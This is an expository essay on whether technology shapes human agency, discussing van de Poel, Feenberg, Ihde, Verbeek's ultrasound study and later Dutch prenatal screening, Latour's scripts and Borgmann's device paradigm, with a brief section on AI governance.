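# Does technology shape human agency, and what should designers do about it?

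## The dispute over whether technology is a neutral tool

Philosophers of technology disagree about whether tools are neutral. Some think a tool only serves whatever purpose its user has. Others think tools also affect what people notice, how they act and what they come to want.

The car is an everyday example. Someone who walks to a friend's house across town may want to arrive soon, but may also want some air or a look at the shops. When the same person drives, speed becomes the default aim. The navigation screen ranks routes by minutes, other drivers expect everyone to keep up, and a slow trip needs a justification. Friedrich Rapp, in *The Material and Cultural Aspects of Technology*, describes the car as a multiplier because it increases the efficiency and range of human locomotion, much as the telephone extends hearing. Franck Damour (2022), in *Driving, a spiritual experience*, denies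 that the car is a neutral accessory, because it changes people's perception of the world and their access to it. Both descriptions can be true, since a machine can extend a capacity people already had and, in doing so, change which uses of that capacity seem worth the time.

The debate concerns both whether technology shapes human agency (people's capacity to form their own purposes and act on them) and whether people can control technology. Answering yes to one question does not settle the other. For example, years of driving may have led a town's residents to measure every journey in minutes, but their council can still close the centre to cars.

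An artefact is a thing that people make to perform a function, from a cup to a computer program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* (updated 2026) excludes by-products and waste, since nobody makes those for a purpose. "Technology" is a wider term that covers artefacts and the ways people devise and produce them. But the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon argued in the 1950s that knives and hammers are mere utensils, and that only machines whose operation helps to maintain the conditions they run under count as technological objects. If Simondon is right, philosophers can't assume that what is true of hammers is also true of computers.

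### Three perspectives, and the neutral tool beside them

In *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society* (2020), Ibo van de Poel distinguishes three views of technology found among philosophers, engineers and the wider public. Some see it as an autonomous force, some as a human product, and some as something that evolves together with society.

Those who see technology as an autonomous force assume that technology as a whole develops by its own laws, with little or no room for human choice, and that it determines the course of society. Writers often call both assumptions "determinism", but it is clearer to call the first "autonomous technology" and the second "technological determinism". The second could be true without the first, since engineers might be free to choose what they invent and still have no say over how an invention affects society.

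Both optimists and pessimists hold this view. Van de Poel finds it in common remarks such as "technological progress is inevitable", which usually express confidence that the progress will be good. The pessimistic version appears in a 2000 essay by Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, who feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would destroy humanity. Optimists see no need for a remedy, while pessimists have hardly any to offer besides abandoning modern technology.

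People who regard technology as a human product hold that people can choose how new technologies develop, shaping them by their interests and values, and that different products embody different values depending on their design. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human being, fit this view because engineers are meant to build robots that obey them. The work of the sociologist Wiebe Bijker also fits. He argued that different social groups interpret the same artefact differently and that the interpretation that prevails sets the path of later development. Van de Poel points out that Bijker's model doesn't treat what is technically feasible at a given time as an independent factor.

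The co-evolutionary perspective is partly a response to that kind of overconfidence. It assumes that technology and society evolve together without either fully determining the other, that some aspects of technological development are very hard to change, and that technology brings novelty, with consequences nobody expected or intended. The resistance to change is largely social, because organisations grow complex around a technology, investors have money in it, and powerful groups come to depend on it. The difficulty of change and the unexpected consequences together create the dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980, now called the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology is easy to change before its effects are known but hard to change afterwards.

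People who see technology as a human product usually try to foresee its effects during research and design. Van de Poel thinks this is sensible but incomplete, because some effects cannot be foreseen. He suggests also delaying the point at which a society becomes locked in to a technology, so that the society has time to experiment and learn.

If technology and society evolve together, the values by which people judge a technology may change along with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the mechanical ventilator, which made it possible to keep patients breathing who had no brain activity and no chance of recovery. "Brain death" entered the language as a concept for dealing with their situation, and there had been little need for it before. Designers who are told to follow society's values are therefore following something that can change. As van de Poel points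 out, this need not mean that any value is as good as another, because new situations may require values that the old ones did not.

Van de Poel prefers the co-evolutionary perspective because it can include insights from the other two and because he considers it more accurate, though he admits that this is hard to demonstrate.

The neutral-tool view is not among the three. Its core is the neutrality thesis, the claim that artefacts carry no values of their own and that only their uses are good or bad. Andrew Feenberg (2003), in *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, a lecture to undergraduates in Japan, calls the view instrumentalism and describes it as the one most people in modern societies hold without reflection. To place it, Feenberg crosses the question of values with the question of control:

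| | Technology is autonomous | People control technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology is neutral** | Determinism | Instrumentalism |
| **Technology is value-laden** | Substantivism | Critical theory |

In this chart, calling technology "autonomous" means that the people who develop it follow its internal laws and are not free to decide the next step. Substantivists think that technology imposes a way of life devoted to efficiency and power, and that people cannot change its direction. Critical theorists, including Feenberg, agree that technology carries values but think that different designs can carry different ones, and that citizens could have a say in the choice.

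On this chart, instrumentalists are close to those who see technology as a human product, since both believe that people are in charge. They disagree about a car that is still being designed. An instrumentalist sees a device that drivers will use well or badly, while the other side sees a set of value choices that the engineers have already made. The co-evolutionary perspective does not fit in a single cell, because its adherents think the degree of human control varies with how embedded a technology has become.

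Feenberg uses Japan in the Meiji era, which began in 1868, to illustrate the dispute between instrumentalism and determinism. The government imported Western technology, believing it could strengthen the country and keep its traditional values, an idea summed up in the slogan *wakon yosai*, "Japanese spirit, Western technique". The technology soon appeared to undermine those values. How much of its distinctiveness Japan kept is still disputed, so the case does not settle which view is right. It is also stronger evidence that technology affects people's values than that nobody could have steered the technology, since the government chose what to import and might have chosen differently.

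### Two traditions, and the meaning of "humanistic"

Philosophers also start from different assumptions about technology. In *Thinking through Technology* (1994), Carl Mitcham distinguished engineering philosophers of technology, who assume that technology is central to human life, from humanities philosophers of technology, who are concerned with its moral and cultural limits. In *Notes Toward a Philosophy of Meta-Technology* (1995), he wrote that the engineering philosophers take technological thought and action as the model for all human thought and action, while the humanities philosophers regard it as one dimension of human life among several and want to keep it within bounds.

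Mitcham illustrates the humanities side's worry with an example adapted from the philosopher Lorenzo Simpson. Neighbours could spend a week painting a house together with brushes, or a helicopter could drop a "paint bomb" that sprays the whole house in a minute, at about the same cost. Someone who counts only the result would see no difference except the time, and would choose the bomb. But painting together also keeps up the neighbours' practice of helping one another, and for that purpose the week is not wasted. Mitcham does not accept Simpson's conclusion that modern technology is empty of meaning, because people enjoy using technology for its own sake, as the hours they already spent on the World Wide Web in 1995 showed.

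The engineering half of the distinction has held up less well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of the engineering philosophers on Mitcham's list were isolated figures with little in common. A more coherent group, usually called analytic philosophers of technology, has studied design, technical knowledge and the nature of artefacts since the 1960s, but it did not develop from those earlier figures. Van de Poel nevertheless calls the study of these subjects "engineering philosophy of technology", so the label is ambiguous. The dispute about neutral tools draws on both the engineering and humanities camps, but the question of how technology affects human agency comes mainly from the humanities.

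Inquiry into that question is humanistic in that it uses the methods of the humanities and shares their concerns. The word "humanist" often means something stronger. In *Cultivating humanity*, Peter-Paul Verbeek (2009) uses it for the position, dominant in ethics since the Enlightenment, that the individual person is the source of moral decisions. He argues that artefacts now help shape people's practices and experiences, and that the ethics of technology should therefore be "non-humanist". A researcher can accept or reject this proposal and still do humanistic work, which does not require the belief that humans are the only source of agency.

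Some critics would go further and remove humans from the centre of the account. The sociologist Mark Carrigan calls this a confusion in his 2017 blog post *The question of the human in philosophy of technology*. He argues that people build artefacts, use them and turn them against one another, in settings full of other people, so any explanation of artefacts will involve human beings. Carrigan grants that human-centred accounts have tended to neglect everything else. His reply is effective against leaving people out, but it does not settle whether people share agency with the things they make.

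### From technology as a whole to particular technologies

The critics who set the terms of the twentieth-century debate were reacting to an older optimism. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes promised that science would make humanity master and possessor of nature. Philip Brey's *Philosophy of Technology after the Empirical Turn* (2010) describes how philosophers came to doubt that promise after two world wars, Auschwitz, Hiroshima, monotonous factory work and environmental damage. Martin Heidegger argued that modern technology makes the whole world appear as a stock of resources, and Jacques Ellul portrayed technology as an unstoppable force that remakes institutions by its own logic. Both wrote about technology in general and said little about particular machines.

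By the 1980s this approach was losing influence, and Brey records three complaints against it. The first was that it was one-sidedly negative. The second was that it portrayed technology as unstoppable, while researchers in the new field of science and technology studies were finding that its development depended on circumstances and choices and could have gone differently. The third was that it was too abstract. A philosopher who writes only about technology in general has little evidence for sweeping claims about it and little advice for anyone trying to improve a particular device. The third complaint was probably the most damaging, because it applied to favorable and hostile accounts of technology alike.

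The next development is called the empirical turn, and Brey distinguishes two such turns. In the first, Joseph Pitt, Peter Kroes and Anthonie Meijers wanted philosophers to study engineering itself before its social consequences. In the second, philosophers kept the old concern with human life but studied it through particular technologies. Don Ihde founded postphenomenology, the school that studies how particular technologies shape human experience, and Bruno Latour argued that artefacts take part in human action. Verbeek drew on both and extended the analysis to morality. All three study mediation, which is how technologies help shape the way people experience the world and act in it.

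Bas de Boer and Jochem Zwier (2024), in *Phenomenology and the Philosophy of Technology*, describe the change as a shift from asking what technology is to asking how it affects people. Knowing that humans made a social media platform and that it serves communication tells us very little about how it affects the meaning of friendship or a user's sense of identity. De Boer and Zwier also report that some philosophers now criticise the focus on particular cases and call for a "terrestrial turn" back to technology as a whole, because studying one artefact at a time may miss what technology is doing to the planet.

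### Language models and AI agents

The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence. A language model is an AI system trained on text to answer questions and write. An AI agent is a language model that also carries out tasks, for instance by searching the web, running software or sending messages.

In 2020, Van de Poel used AI as a test case and found all three perspectives in the public discussion. Governments and companies that called AI inescapable treated it as an autonomous force, as did the physicist Stephen Hawking, who warned that it could end mankind. A European Union expert group treated it as a human product when it published ethical principles for AI in 2019, including respect for human autonomy. Van de Poel found the principles more useful than the warnings for deciding what to build, but thought that their supporters might overestimate how far anyone could control the outcome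 and overlook effects that appear only in use.

The co-evolutionary alternative was to introduce AI gradually, through small, supervised experiments, as medicine does with new drugs. Drug trials protect patients because a regulator can keep a drug off the market until the results are in. Van de Poel concedes that the proposal may sound idealistic for AI, because AI can give a country an advantage in trade and war, and some governments are much less interested than others in developing it responsibly.

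## How technologies shape perception

Someone who drives a nail into a wall watches the nail and hardly notices the hammer. Martin Heidegger built an analysis of tools on this observation in 1927. He called a tool "ready-to-hand" while it works and its user focuses on the job. If the hammer's head comes loose, the carpenter stops and looks at it, and the hammer becomes "present-at-hand", an object to inspect. Verbeek (2006), in *Materializing Morality*, concludes from this analysis that a tool in use links a person to the world and helps shape how that world appears. This influence is hard to notice because people stop looking at a tool that works well.

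### Ihde's four relations

Heidegger's contrast covers working tools and broken ones. Don Ihde, the founder of postphenomenology, wanted to describe more of the ways people deal with technologies, and in 1990 he distinguished four. FutureLearn's *What can we learn from Don Ihde?*, a course text from the University of Twente, gives a schema for each. In these schemas, brackets group what belongs together, and an arrow points to whatever has the person's attention.

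| Relation | Schema | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Embodiment** | (human – technology) → world | A person perceives the world through the technology and hardly perceives the technology itself | Glasses |
| **Hermeneutic** | human → (technology – world) | A person reads a representation of the world that the technology produces | A thermometer |
| **Alterity** | human → technology (world) | A person interacts with the technology itself, and the world recedes | A cash machine |
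| **Background** | human (technology / world) | The technology forms the setting of an experience, and nobody attends to it | Central heating |

The schema puts glasses on the wearer's side, since the wearer looks through them at the street, and a thermometer on the world's side. A reading of minus five doesn't feel cold, and only a person who can interpret it knows what it means, so this relation is called "hermeneutic". Someone using a cash machine attends to the machine itself. The schema has no arrow for central heating, although the heating affects everything people do in the room.

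The four relations classify ways of using a device, so one device can appear in all of them. People talk to a friend through a phone, read the temperature off its screen, struggle with its settings, and hear its notifications while listening to someone else.

Ihde's definition of embodiment fits his examples less neatly than the table suggests. Brey (2000), in *Technology and Embodiment in Ihde and Merleau-Ponty*, points out that the definition concerns perceiving through a thing, while Ihde's examples include the hammer, which people use to act. Ihde could answer that a carpenter feels the wall through the hammer, but that answer doesn't work for the car, an example he took from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. A practised driver senses whether the car will fit through a gap, but doesn't feel the sides of the gap through the car.

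Brey takes a solution from Merleau-Ponty. People have a "body schema", an unreflective sense of where their body is and what it can do, and with practice a tool can become part of it. Once it does, the tool can extend perception, movement, or, in many cases, both. This account seems right, and it covers the hammer, which had been left out.

FutureLearn's *Verbeek’s theory of technological mediation* describes relations that Verbeek has since added for newer devices. In "fusion" a technology merges with the body, as a cochlear implant does. In "immersion" it merges with surroundings that respond to people, as when a hospital bed detects that a patient has fallen out. "Augmentation" adds a second layer of information to what someone sees, as smart glasses do.

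### Amplification, reduction and multistability

According to Ihde, any instrument that mediates perception amplifies some aspects of a thing and reduces others. An infrared image of a tree, for example, leaves out most of what the naked eye would see but shows whether the tree is healthy.

Ihde calls this power to transform perception "technological intentionality". Phenomenologists use "intentionality" to mean that experience is always directed at something, as seeing is always seeing something. An infrared camera directs its user towards the tree's health and away from its colours, without having any wishes or plans. Verbeek, in *The Technological Mediation of Morality*, agrees that artefacts can't act deliberately, and traces "intention" to the Latin *intendere*, to direct. Whether directing perception gives artefacts any share in moral agency is a separate dispute.

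The idea that technologies amplify and reduce what people perceive fits cases where people can compare what an instrument shows with what they perceive without it. A photographer, for example, can put down the camera and look at the tree. Astronomers can't make this comparison with a radio telescope, because it detects radiation that is invisible to the eye and translates it into something they can read. Verbeek concludes that in such cases the mediated perception is itself the original. Astronomers can still check one telescope against another, so the result isn't an invention.

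An instrument's influence also depends on what people use it for. The telephone and the typewriter began as aids for people who were hard of hearing or blind, and only later came into general use. Ihde calls this multistability, meaning that one artefact can settle into different uses and meanings in different settings. He compares it to the Necker cube, a line drawing that viewers can see as a cube from above or below, or as a flat, six-legged insect in a six-sided cell of its web.

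The Twente course text concludes that technologies have no essence and are only what they are in use. The examples don't require so strong a conclusion. The telephone could change roles because it carries voices in both, and no change of culture would have turned it into an infrared camera. If use alone determined what a technology is, the device itself would contribute nothing, and it would make no sense to claim that instruments direct perception.

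### The stronger claim

Everything so far fits a modest view in which there is a person, a tree, and an instrument that changes how the tree looks to the person. Someone who believes that tools are neutral could accept all of that.

Verbeek thinks the modest view is mistaken because it treats the person and the thing as fixed beforehand. In his view, the relation between them "constitutes" both, so what each is takes shape within it. *Technological Mediation without Empirical Borders* (Ritter, 2024) quotes Verbeek and Robert Rosenberger, who compare intentionality to a fountain from which the person and the thing both come, rather than a bridge that joins them.

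By "the world" Verbeek means reality as people interpret it, and by "the subject" he means a person in a particular situation. The role or identity that each has for the other takes shape in their relation. He does not mean, as a literal reading might suggest, that people and trees come into existence whenever somebody picks up a camera.

One way to distinguish the two claims is to imagine taking the instrument away. The modest view is enough if people would lose only some information, but Verbeek is at least partly right if they would also stop being the same sort of agents, dealing with the same sort of object. His main evidence is a study of obstetric ultrasound.

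### The ultrasound study

When Verbeek published the study in 2007, pregnant couples in the Netherlands could have two routine scans. The first, at 10 to 12 weeks, dated the pregnancy. Clinicians could also use it to estimate the risk of Down's syndrome from the thickness of the fold at the back of the fetus's neck, usually together with a blood test. At the second, at 20 weeks, they examined the fetus's whole body for defects. Couples then still had time to decide whether to have an abortion, which Dutch law allowed under certain conditions until the 24th week.

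An ultrasound scan is a hermeneutic relation in Ihde's sense, because the machine translates reflected sound into a picture that somebody has to interpret. Verbeek writes that a fetus at 11 weeks, which he puts at about 8.5 centimetres and 30 grams, looks as big as a newborn baby on the screen. The picture also leaves out the mother. Margarete Sandelowski, one of the researchers Verbeek draws on, wrote that the fetus appears to float in space, as if it had already been born. Once a scan reveals the sex, the parents can start using a name, and the first print often goes into the baby album. Verbeek argues that this is how parents come to experience the fetus as a separate person.

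Expectant parents also come to experience the fetus as a patient. Software measures its body and presents the results as medical variables and risks of particular diseases. Pregnancy becomes a medical process that professionals have to monitor, and a congenital defect becomes suffering that somebody could have prevented.

The scan also changes relations within the family. The mother loses her privileged knowledge of the fetus to the professionals who read the screen. Once the fetus looks like a separate and vulnerable being, her body looks like its environment, possibly a dangerous one, and other people take an interest in how she lives. Fathers tend to gain from the scan, because they can see the fetus for themselves and because employers give them time off more readily for a medical examination than for a visit to the midwife.

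Verbeek thinks the most important change is that expecting parents now have to decide whether the pregnancy will continue. An ultrasound scan may encourage abortion by making a disability preventable, or discourage it by strengthening the parents' attachment, which is why opponents of abortion use ultrasound pictures. Where nearly everyone has a scan, refusing one is also a deliberate choice, so it doesn't bring back the earlier situation. Even a couple who only want to know the due date will find it hard not to watch the face of the person doing the scan for signs of a problem.

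Verbeek offers evidence that this affects what people do. The neck measurement gives only a probability of Down's syndrome, and parents who wanted certainty needed amniocentesis, in which a doctor samples the fluid around the fetus. In 2007 Verbeek put its risk of miscarriage at about 1 in 250. He infers that for many parents, avoiding a child with Down's syndrome mattered more than the risk of losing a healthy one. But their choice also depends on how likely each outcome is. A woman who faces a 1 in 50 chance of Down's syndrome might accept a 1 in 250 chance of miscarriage even if she thinks a miscarriage would be worse.

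The other piece of evidence is that the 20-week scan appeared to increase abortions for milder defects such as a cleft lip. Verbeek's source was a December 2006 report in the newspaper *Trouw*, which is weak support for a causal claim.

### Dutch screening since 2007

Much of what Verbeek described has changed. *Prenatal screening and pregnancy outcome* (2026), a report from EUROCAT Northern Netherlands, a regional register of congenital anomalies, gives the main dates. In April 2014 Dutch women at raised risk gained access to the non-invasive prenatal test (NIPT), which screens a sample of the mother's blood for Down's syndrome and two rarer conditions. From April 2017 any pregnant woman could have it as a first test. The older test, which combined a neck measurement with a blood test, ended in October 2021. NIPT became a permanent part of the national programme in April 2023, according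 to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament.

In September 2021, the government also introduced a scan at about 13 weeks as part of a scientific study. According to Ministerie van VWS's *Prenatale screening* (2026), a letter from the Dutch health ministry, 73.5 per cent of pregnant women had NIPT in 2024, up from 51.2 per cent in 2020. In 2024, 79.8 per cent had the 13-week scan and 86.9 per cent had the 20-week scan.

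Dagblad010's *Geen 13 wekenecho meer voor zwangere vrouwen na 2027* (2026) reports that the health minister, Sophie Hermans, decided in October 2026, on the advice of the Health Council, to end the 13-week scan after 2027. In the first year of the study, sonographers carried out 129,704 scans and found 531 anomalies. They wrongly suspected an anomaly in 775 cases and missed an anomaly in 1,164, though most of these are not yet visible at 13 weeks. Dagblad010's *Gezondheidsraad tegen structureel invoeren 13 wekenecho* (2026) reports that the council's vice-chair, Selma Tromp, said the scan should have caught at least 150 of the missed anomalies.

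In Verbeek's study, ultrasound leads parents to experience the fetus as a person and also makes them decision-makers. The move to NIPT makes it possible to separate these effects. NIPT is a blood test, so it produces no picture that enlarges the fetus or shows it apart from its mother, but it leaves parents with the same decision about Down's syndrome. The role of decision-maker therefore comes from prenatal testing in general and doesn't depend on how ultrasound shapes perception, though the experience of the fetus as a person may well depend on the picture.

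The decision is also a matter of policy. The ministry says it offers NIPT and both scans to give the pregnant woman and her partner reproductive options, whereas it screens for infections to improve health. Verbeek wrote that an innocent look into the womb could lead couples into a decision they never chose to face. The Dutch government now openly offers them that decision, along with counselling. But the counsellors may not always prepare people for it. Researchers at Amsterdam UMC, a university hospital, found that counsellors focused on exchanging information and gave less help with exploring personal values.

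### Constitution, or new information and options?

A sceptic can explain the case more simply by saying that parents could always make choices and care about a child. On this view, screening gave them facts and options they had lacked, and they chose accordingly. The Dutch member of parliament Wieke Paulusma made a similar argument in September 2026, when she defended the 13-week scan by saying that parents always have a right to information about their child, according to NPO Radio 1's *De stadaard 13 wekenecho wordt mogelijk weer afgeschaft*.

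The simpler description explains the decision-making role quite well, because any new option changes the meaning of the old ones. Once a town has a railway station, residents who drive to work have chosen not to take the train, and nobody would conclude that the railway has constituted a new kind of subject. Verbeek could correctly reply that deciding whether a child will be born affects how people understand themselves, and commuting doesn't. But that difference reflects how serious the decision is, and doesn't show that the parents were a different sort of agent before.

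This part of Verbeek's account is also difficult to test. More than a quarter of pregnant women in the Netherlands did not have NIPT in 2024, so the social norm doesn't compel anyone. But Verbeek counts both accepting and refusing the test as choices that the technology has brought about. If both responses confirm his claim, uptake figures can't be evidence against it.

Verbeek has a better case with the ultrasound image. If parents know that the fetus is 8.5 centimetres long and inside its mother's body but still feel that they have met a baby, new information doesn't explain the feeling, since those facts should make it less likely. A researcher could test this by giving some parents the findings in words and others the same findings with the image, then comparing how they spoke about the fetus and what they decided. Verbeek relies on other scholars' interpretations of ultrasound practice,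 which make the effect plausible but don't measure it.

The register in the northern Netherlands covers pregnancies from 2010 to 2024. Among those in which doctors diagnosed Down's syndrome before birth, 86 per cent ended in termination when the first sign came from NIPT or the older combined test, and 58 per cent when it came from an ultrasound scan. The two groups may well have differed before anyone saw an ultrasound picture, so the gap doesn't establish that the picture created a bond. Women who take a test for Down's syndrome have already decided that they want to know, and some of the women in the ultrasound group had probably turned the test down.

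The false alarms at 13 weeks show the limits of the idea of constitution. In 775 cases, a fetus without the suspected anomaly became a possible patient until a further scan ruled the anomaly out. Its status came entirely from the screening, much as Verbeek's account would suggest. But the alarms were false because the first scan's result did not match the facts about the fetus, and the Health Council's objection to the scan depends on such facts. Screening can therefore affect what a fetus is to its parents, but whether the fetus has an anomaly does not depend on the screening.

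Verbeek can accept this limit because he is writing about reality as people interpret it. The study gives some support to the idea that an image can change what parents think they are dealing with, but much less support to the idea that parent and fetus both emerge from the relation.

### Ritter's criticism

Martin Ritter criticises postphenomenology from the opposite direction. He believes that technology conditions human experience at a fundamental level, but objects that postphenomenologists don't fully explain how.

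Ritter thinks part of the problem is that they have no concept of technology. They study a scanner or a smartphone without a principle for choosing it, and without asking what it shares with other devices. A study of smartphones, for example, should lead them to ask what digital technology does wherever it occurs.

Ritter also finds that postphenomenologists don't do what they promise. If people and things emerge from mediation, an explanation of mediation can't begin with people and things that already exist. Yet their case studies begin with a person using a device and then describe how each affects the other. Ritter adds that they underrate the device's effect on the person, since the arrow in their schemas never runs from the technology to the human. That is true of Ihde's four relations, but Verbeek's schema for immersion has an arrow pointing both ways.

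His third objection is to the focus on users, because technologies can also change the experience of people who aren't using them. Someone who is not on a plane still lives in a world that people can fly across. And no one deals with a device in isolation, because both the person and the device belong to larger social and technical systems.

The third objection applies only partly to the ultrasound study, because Verbeek does discuss couples who decline the scan. The first objection applies more strongly. Verbeek chose to study the scanner, and he credited ultrasound with creating a decision that a blood test can also create. He would have been less likely to do this if he had started with prenatal testing as a system, including the law, funding and counselling. *Missing Ihde* raises a related objection, that Ihde overlooks the background that shapes mediation.

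Postphenomenologists can reply that their work is useful because it is detailed. *The Activist Potential of Postmodern Phenomenology of Technology* presents the approach as well suited to understanding people's concrete situations with technologies. A clinic that wants to improve its scan appointments can do more with the observation that parents watch the sonographer's face than with a theory of technology in general. Postphenomenologists can also point out that they have general concepts, such as amplification and reduction, which apply to telescopes as much as to scanners. Ritter himself notes that Ihde's 1990 book included a broader study of culture and the contemporary world, which later work has tended to neglect.

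This is a good answer for designers, but classifying the scan as a hermeneutic relation doesn't explain why an enlarged picture would make parents feel that they have met a baby. Ritter doesn't explain that either. He outlines some principles for a revised phenomenology but declines to commit to a method. The explanation may have to come from experimental psychology, although Ritter insists that phenomenology is a different kind of inquiry.

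## How technologies shape action

An ultrasound scan affects what parents do by changing what they see. Other artefacts affect action more directly. Drivers slow down for a speed bump whatever they think of the speed limit, because hitting the bump fast can damage the car. In 1992 the French sociologist Madeleine Akrich and her colleague Bruno Latour published a vocabulary for this kind of influence, and Verbeek bases much of his account of action on it.

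### Scripts and delegation

Designers have to make assumptions about users, including their skills, tastes and motives. Akrich (1992), in *The De-Scription of Technical Objects*, calls the work of building these assumptions into an object "inscription", and the result a "script". A script is the course of action that an object's design invites or forces its user to take. A two-handled hoe from Angola, for example, suits a woman who works with a child on her back.

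The script of a plastic coffee cup is to throw it away after use, because it won't survive many washes, while the script of a porcelain cup is to wash and reuse it. Neither cup needs a label, since a script is only an observer's description of what the material allows.

In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, Latour (1992) uses a door to explain delegation, which means handing a task or a rule to an artefact. He suggests working out what an artefact does by imagining the work people would have to do without it. Without hinges, anyone entering a building would have to break through the wall and then rebuild it. Hinges reduce this work to a push, but visitors forget to close the door. The owner can try to train every visitor, hire a porter, or delegate the porter's job to a spring. But a strong spring slams the door, so visitors have to pass through quickly and keep their distance from one another.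 Latour, following Akrich, calls the behaviour that an artefact imposes on people "prescription".

A speed bump slows drivers down, as a police officer could, and the French call it a "sleeping policeman". Latour's car enforced the seat-belt law less strictly, with a flashing light and an alarm that continued until he fastened the belt. One morning he held out for twenty seconds before giving in. Engineers can make the enforcement stricter by connecting the ignition to a sensor in the belt, so that the car won't start until the driver has fastened it.

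### How a material script differs from a sign

Verbeek uses the contrast between a traffic sign, which slows drivers through its meaning, and a speed bump, which slows them physically, to show that artefacts can influence people without communicating anything. The speed bump may also change why drivers slow down. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, Latour (1999) imagines a driver on a university campus who used to slow down for the students' safety and now does so to protect the car's suspension. The chancellor watching from a window sees the cars slow down in either case, but Latour thinks more people will respond to the second reason.

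A speed bump also works partly through drivers' understanding, since most recognise it, know what it would do, and brake before they reach it. But the damage it can do doesn't depend on whether they accept the rule. This makes a bump harder to ignore than a sign, but also cruder, since it slows ambulances too.

Signs can also be enough to shape action. Latour complains that Parisians park across painted lines and raised kerbs until the authorities put heavy blocks in the way, yet the same drivers usually stop at red lights, which can't physically stop anyone.

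Designers often combine the two. In a glossary by Akrich and Latour, a hotel manager wants guests to leave their keys at the front desk. The manager asks them, then puts up a notice, and finally attaches a metal weight to each key. Each step gets more guests to comply. The weight works even on guests who don't care about the hotel's problem, because they want to empty their pockets. The example is schematic, but it shows that a script can succeed with some people and fail with others.

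### Programmes of action

Latour calls a person's intended goals and steps a "programme of action". He also applies the term to artefacts, where it means roughly what engineers call a function. An "antiprogramme" is a programme that conflicts with the one under study, such as a hotel guest's habit of leaving with the key when the manager wants it returned. When a person uses an artefact, their two programmes can combine into a new one. Latour calls this shift in goals "translation".

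Verbeek gives the example of a microwave oven. A person wants to prepare meals quickly, and the oven heats food quickly. Verbeek suggests that combining the two might lead the person to eat instant meals regularly and alone, although this was part of neither the person's goal nor the oven's function.

He doesn't spell out the steps, but they are easy to infer. A microwave saves the most time with food that someone else has already cooked, so it favours ready-made meals. Many of these are single portions that heat in a few minutes, so people in a household no longer have to eat together to get a hot dinner. If they all eat when it suits them, the shared meal can disappear without anyone deciding to give it up.

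Verbeek is right to say only that a microwave might lead people to eat separately. A couple who work different shifts may already eat separately and buy a microwave for that reason. To show that the microwave changed their habits, a researcher would have to compare how similar households ate with and without one.

Latour's best-known example of translation is a person with a gun. Someone angry wants revenge but isn't strong enough to take it, so they turn to a gun. Latour sees three possible outcomes. In the first, the person returns to the original goal and the gun is only a tool. In the second, the gun's function determines what the person does. In the third, which he considers more common, the person forms a new goal, as when someone who wanted only to injure now wants to kill. He concludes that the actor is a new composite of the two, a "citizen-gun", rather than either one alone. Both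 have changed, since the person has a new goal and the gun is now aimed at somebody instead of lying in a drawer.

Latour makes the plausible factual claim that a gun can change its holder's goal, though he gives no evidence of how often this happens. He also proposes describing the person and the gun together as a composite actor. It would be simpler to say that a person holding a gun came to want something different, which keeps the important point that people don't always fix their goals before looking for the means.

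The gun and the speed bump also differ in where the user's attention goes. Someone firing a gun attends to the target, as Heidegger's carpenter attends to the nail, while a driver attends to the bump itself. Verbeek concludes that an artefact can influence action whether or not the user is paying attention to it.

### Invitation and inhibition

Verbeek argues that scripts invite some actions and inhibit others, much as instruments amplify and reduce what people perceive. A speed bump invites slow driving and inhibits fast driving. Because the telephone is multistable, it invites people to keep up friendships at a distance only where they use it to communicate.

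The parallel between the infrared image and the microwave is loose. An infrared image shows a tree's health in place of its ordinary colours, so the viewer gains one kind of information by losing the other. But a family that buys a microwave still has its stove. If the family cooks less, the microwave must have inhibited cooking without preventing it. The American philosopher Albert Borgmann offers an explanation of how this can happen.

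### Borgmann's device paradigm

Borgmann (1984), in *The Difference Between Things and Devices*, compares a wood stove with central heating. In Montana a hundred years earlier, people who wanted warmth had to fell trees, split logs, stack the wood and light a fire each morning. Some rooms stayed cold, and the house could catch fire. But the stove was also a hearth where the family gathered, and it gave each of them a job. The father chopped the wood, the mother got the fire going, and the children kept it fed. Borgmann calls such an object a "thing", meaning that people can't have it without the activities and relationships around it.

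Central heating supplies only warmth. Borgmann calls it a "device" and distinguishes its "commodity", which is what the device is for, from the "machinery" that produces the commodity. A commodity is fully available when people can have it instantly, everywhere, safely and easily. The machinery tends to shrink or move out of sight, because anything that required skill or attention would be a burden. Engineers can also replace the machinery completely without changing the commodity, as they did when quartz watches replaced spring-driven ones.

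Borgmann calls this pattern the *device paradigm*. A device supplies a good and removes the effort and skill that used to go with it. People with central heating can still light a fire, but they no longer need to, so a family loses a daily reason to work together and gather in one room. A microwave can inhibit cooking in the same way. Borgmann thinks the commodity, hot food, stays the same while the activities around it disappear, whereas Latour thinks the goal itself may change. Both can be right if a family valued eating together but never had to make it a goal, because cooking for everyone brought it about.

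According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)*, Borgmann rejected both technological determinism and the view that technology is a neutral tool. He thought people could resist the pattern of relying on devices, for instance by making family dinners a regular practice. He granted that a single use of a device, such as turning on the television to follow a hurricane, may be unobjectionable, but he argued that judging each use separately misses how a life changes when most goods come through devices.

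Several critics accuse Borgmann of nostalgia. People light campfires for pleasure, but families who depended on a hearth had to keep it going, which was often drudgery. Borgmann did not want all of that work back, and he distinguished bad burdens, such as dying of cholera, from good ones, such as the effort of preparing a meal with friends.

Verbeek argues more precisely that Borgmann conflates two kinds of engagement, the effort a result requires and the meaning people find in activities they value for their own sake. Devices reduce the effort, but they threaten the meaning only indirectly and sometimes add to it, as when a CD player lets more people listen to music. This seems right, so critics of a device have to show what people lost besides effort. Borgmann could accept part of the objection, since he came to treat things and devices as two ends of a continuum and agreed that some equipment,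 such as skis, supports engagement.

### Ignored scripts and unintended effects

Users don't always follow a technology's script. Latour found the seat-belt sensor so irritating that he had his mechanic disconnect it. Engineers then introduced a belt that straps the driver in when the door closes.

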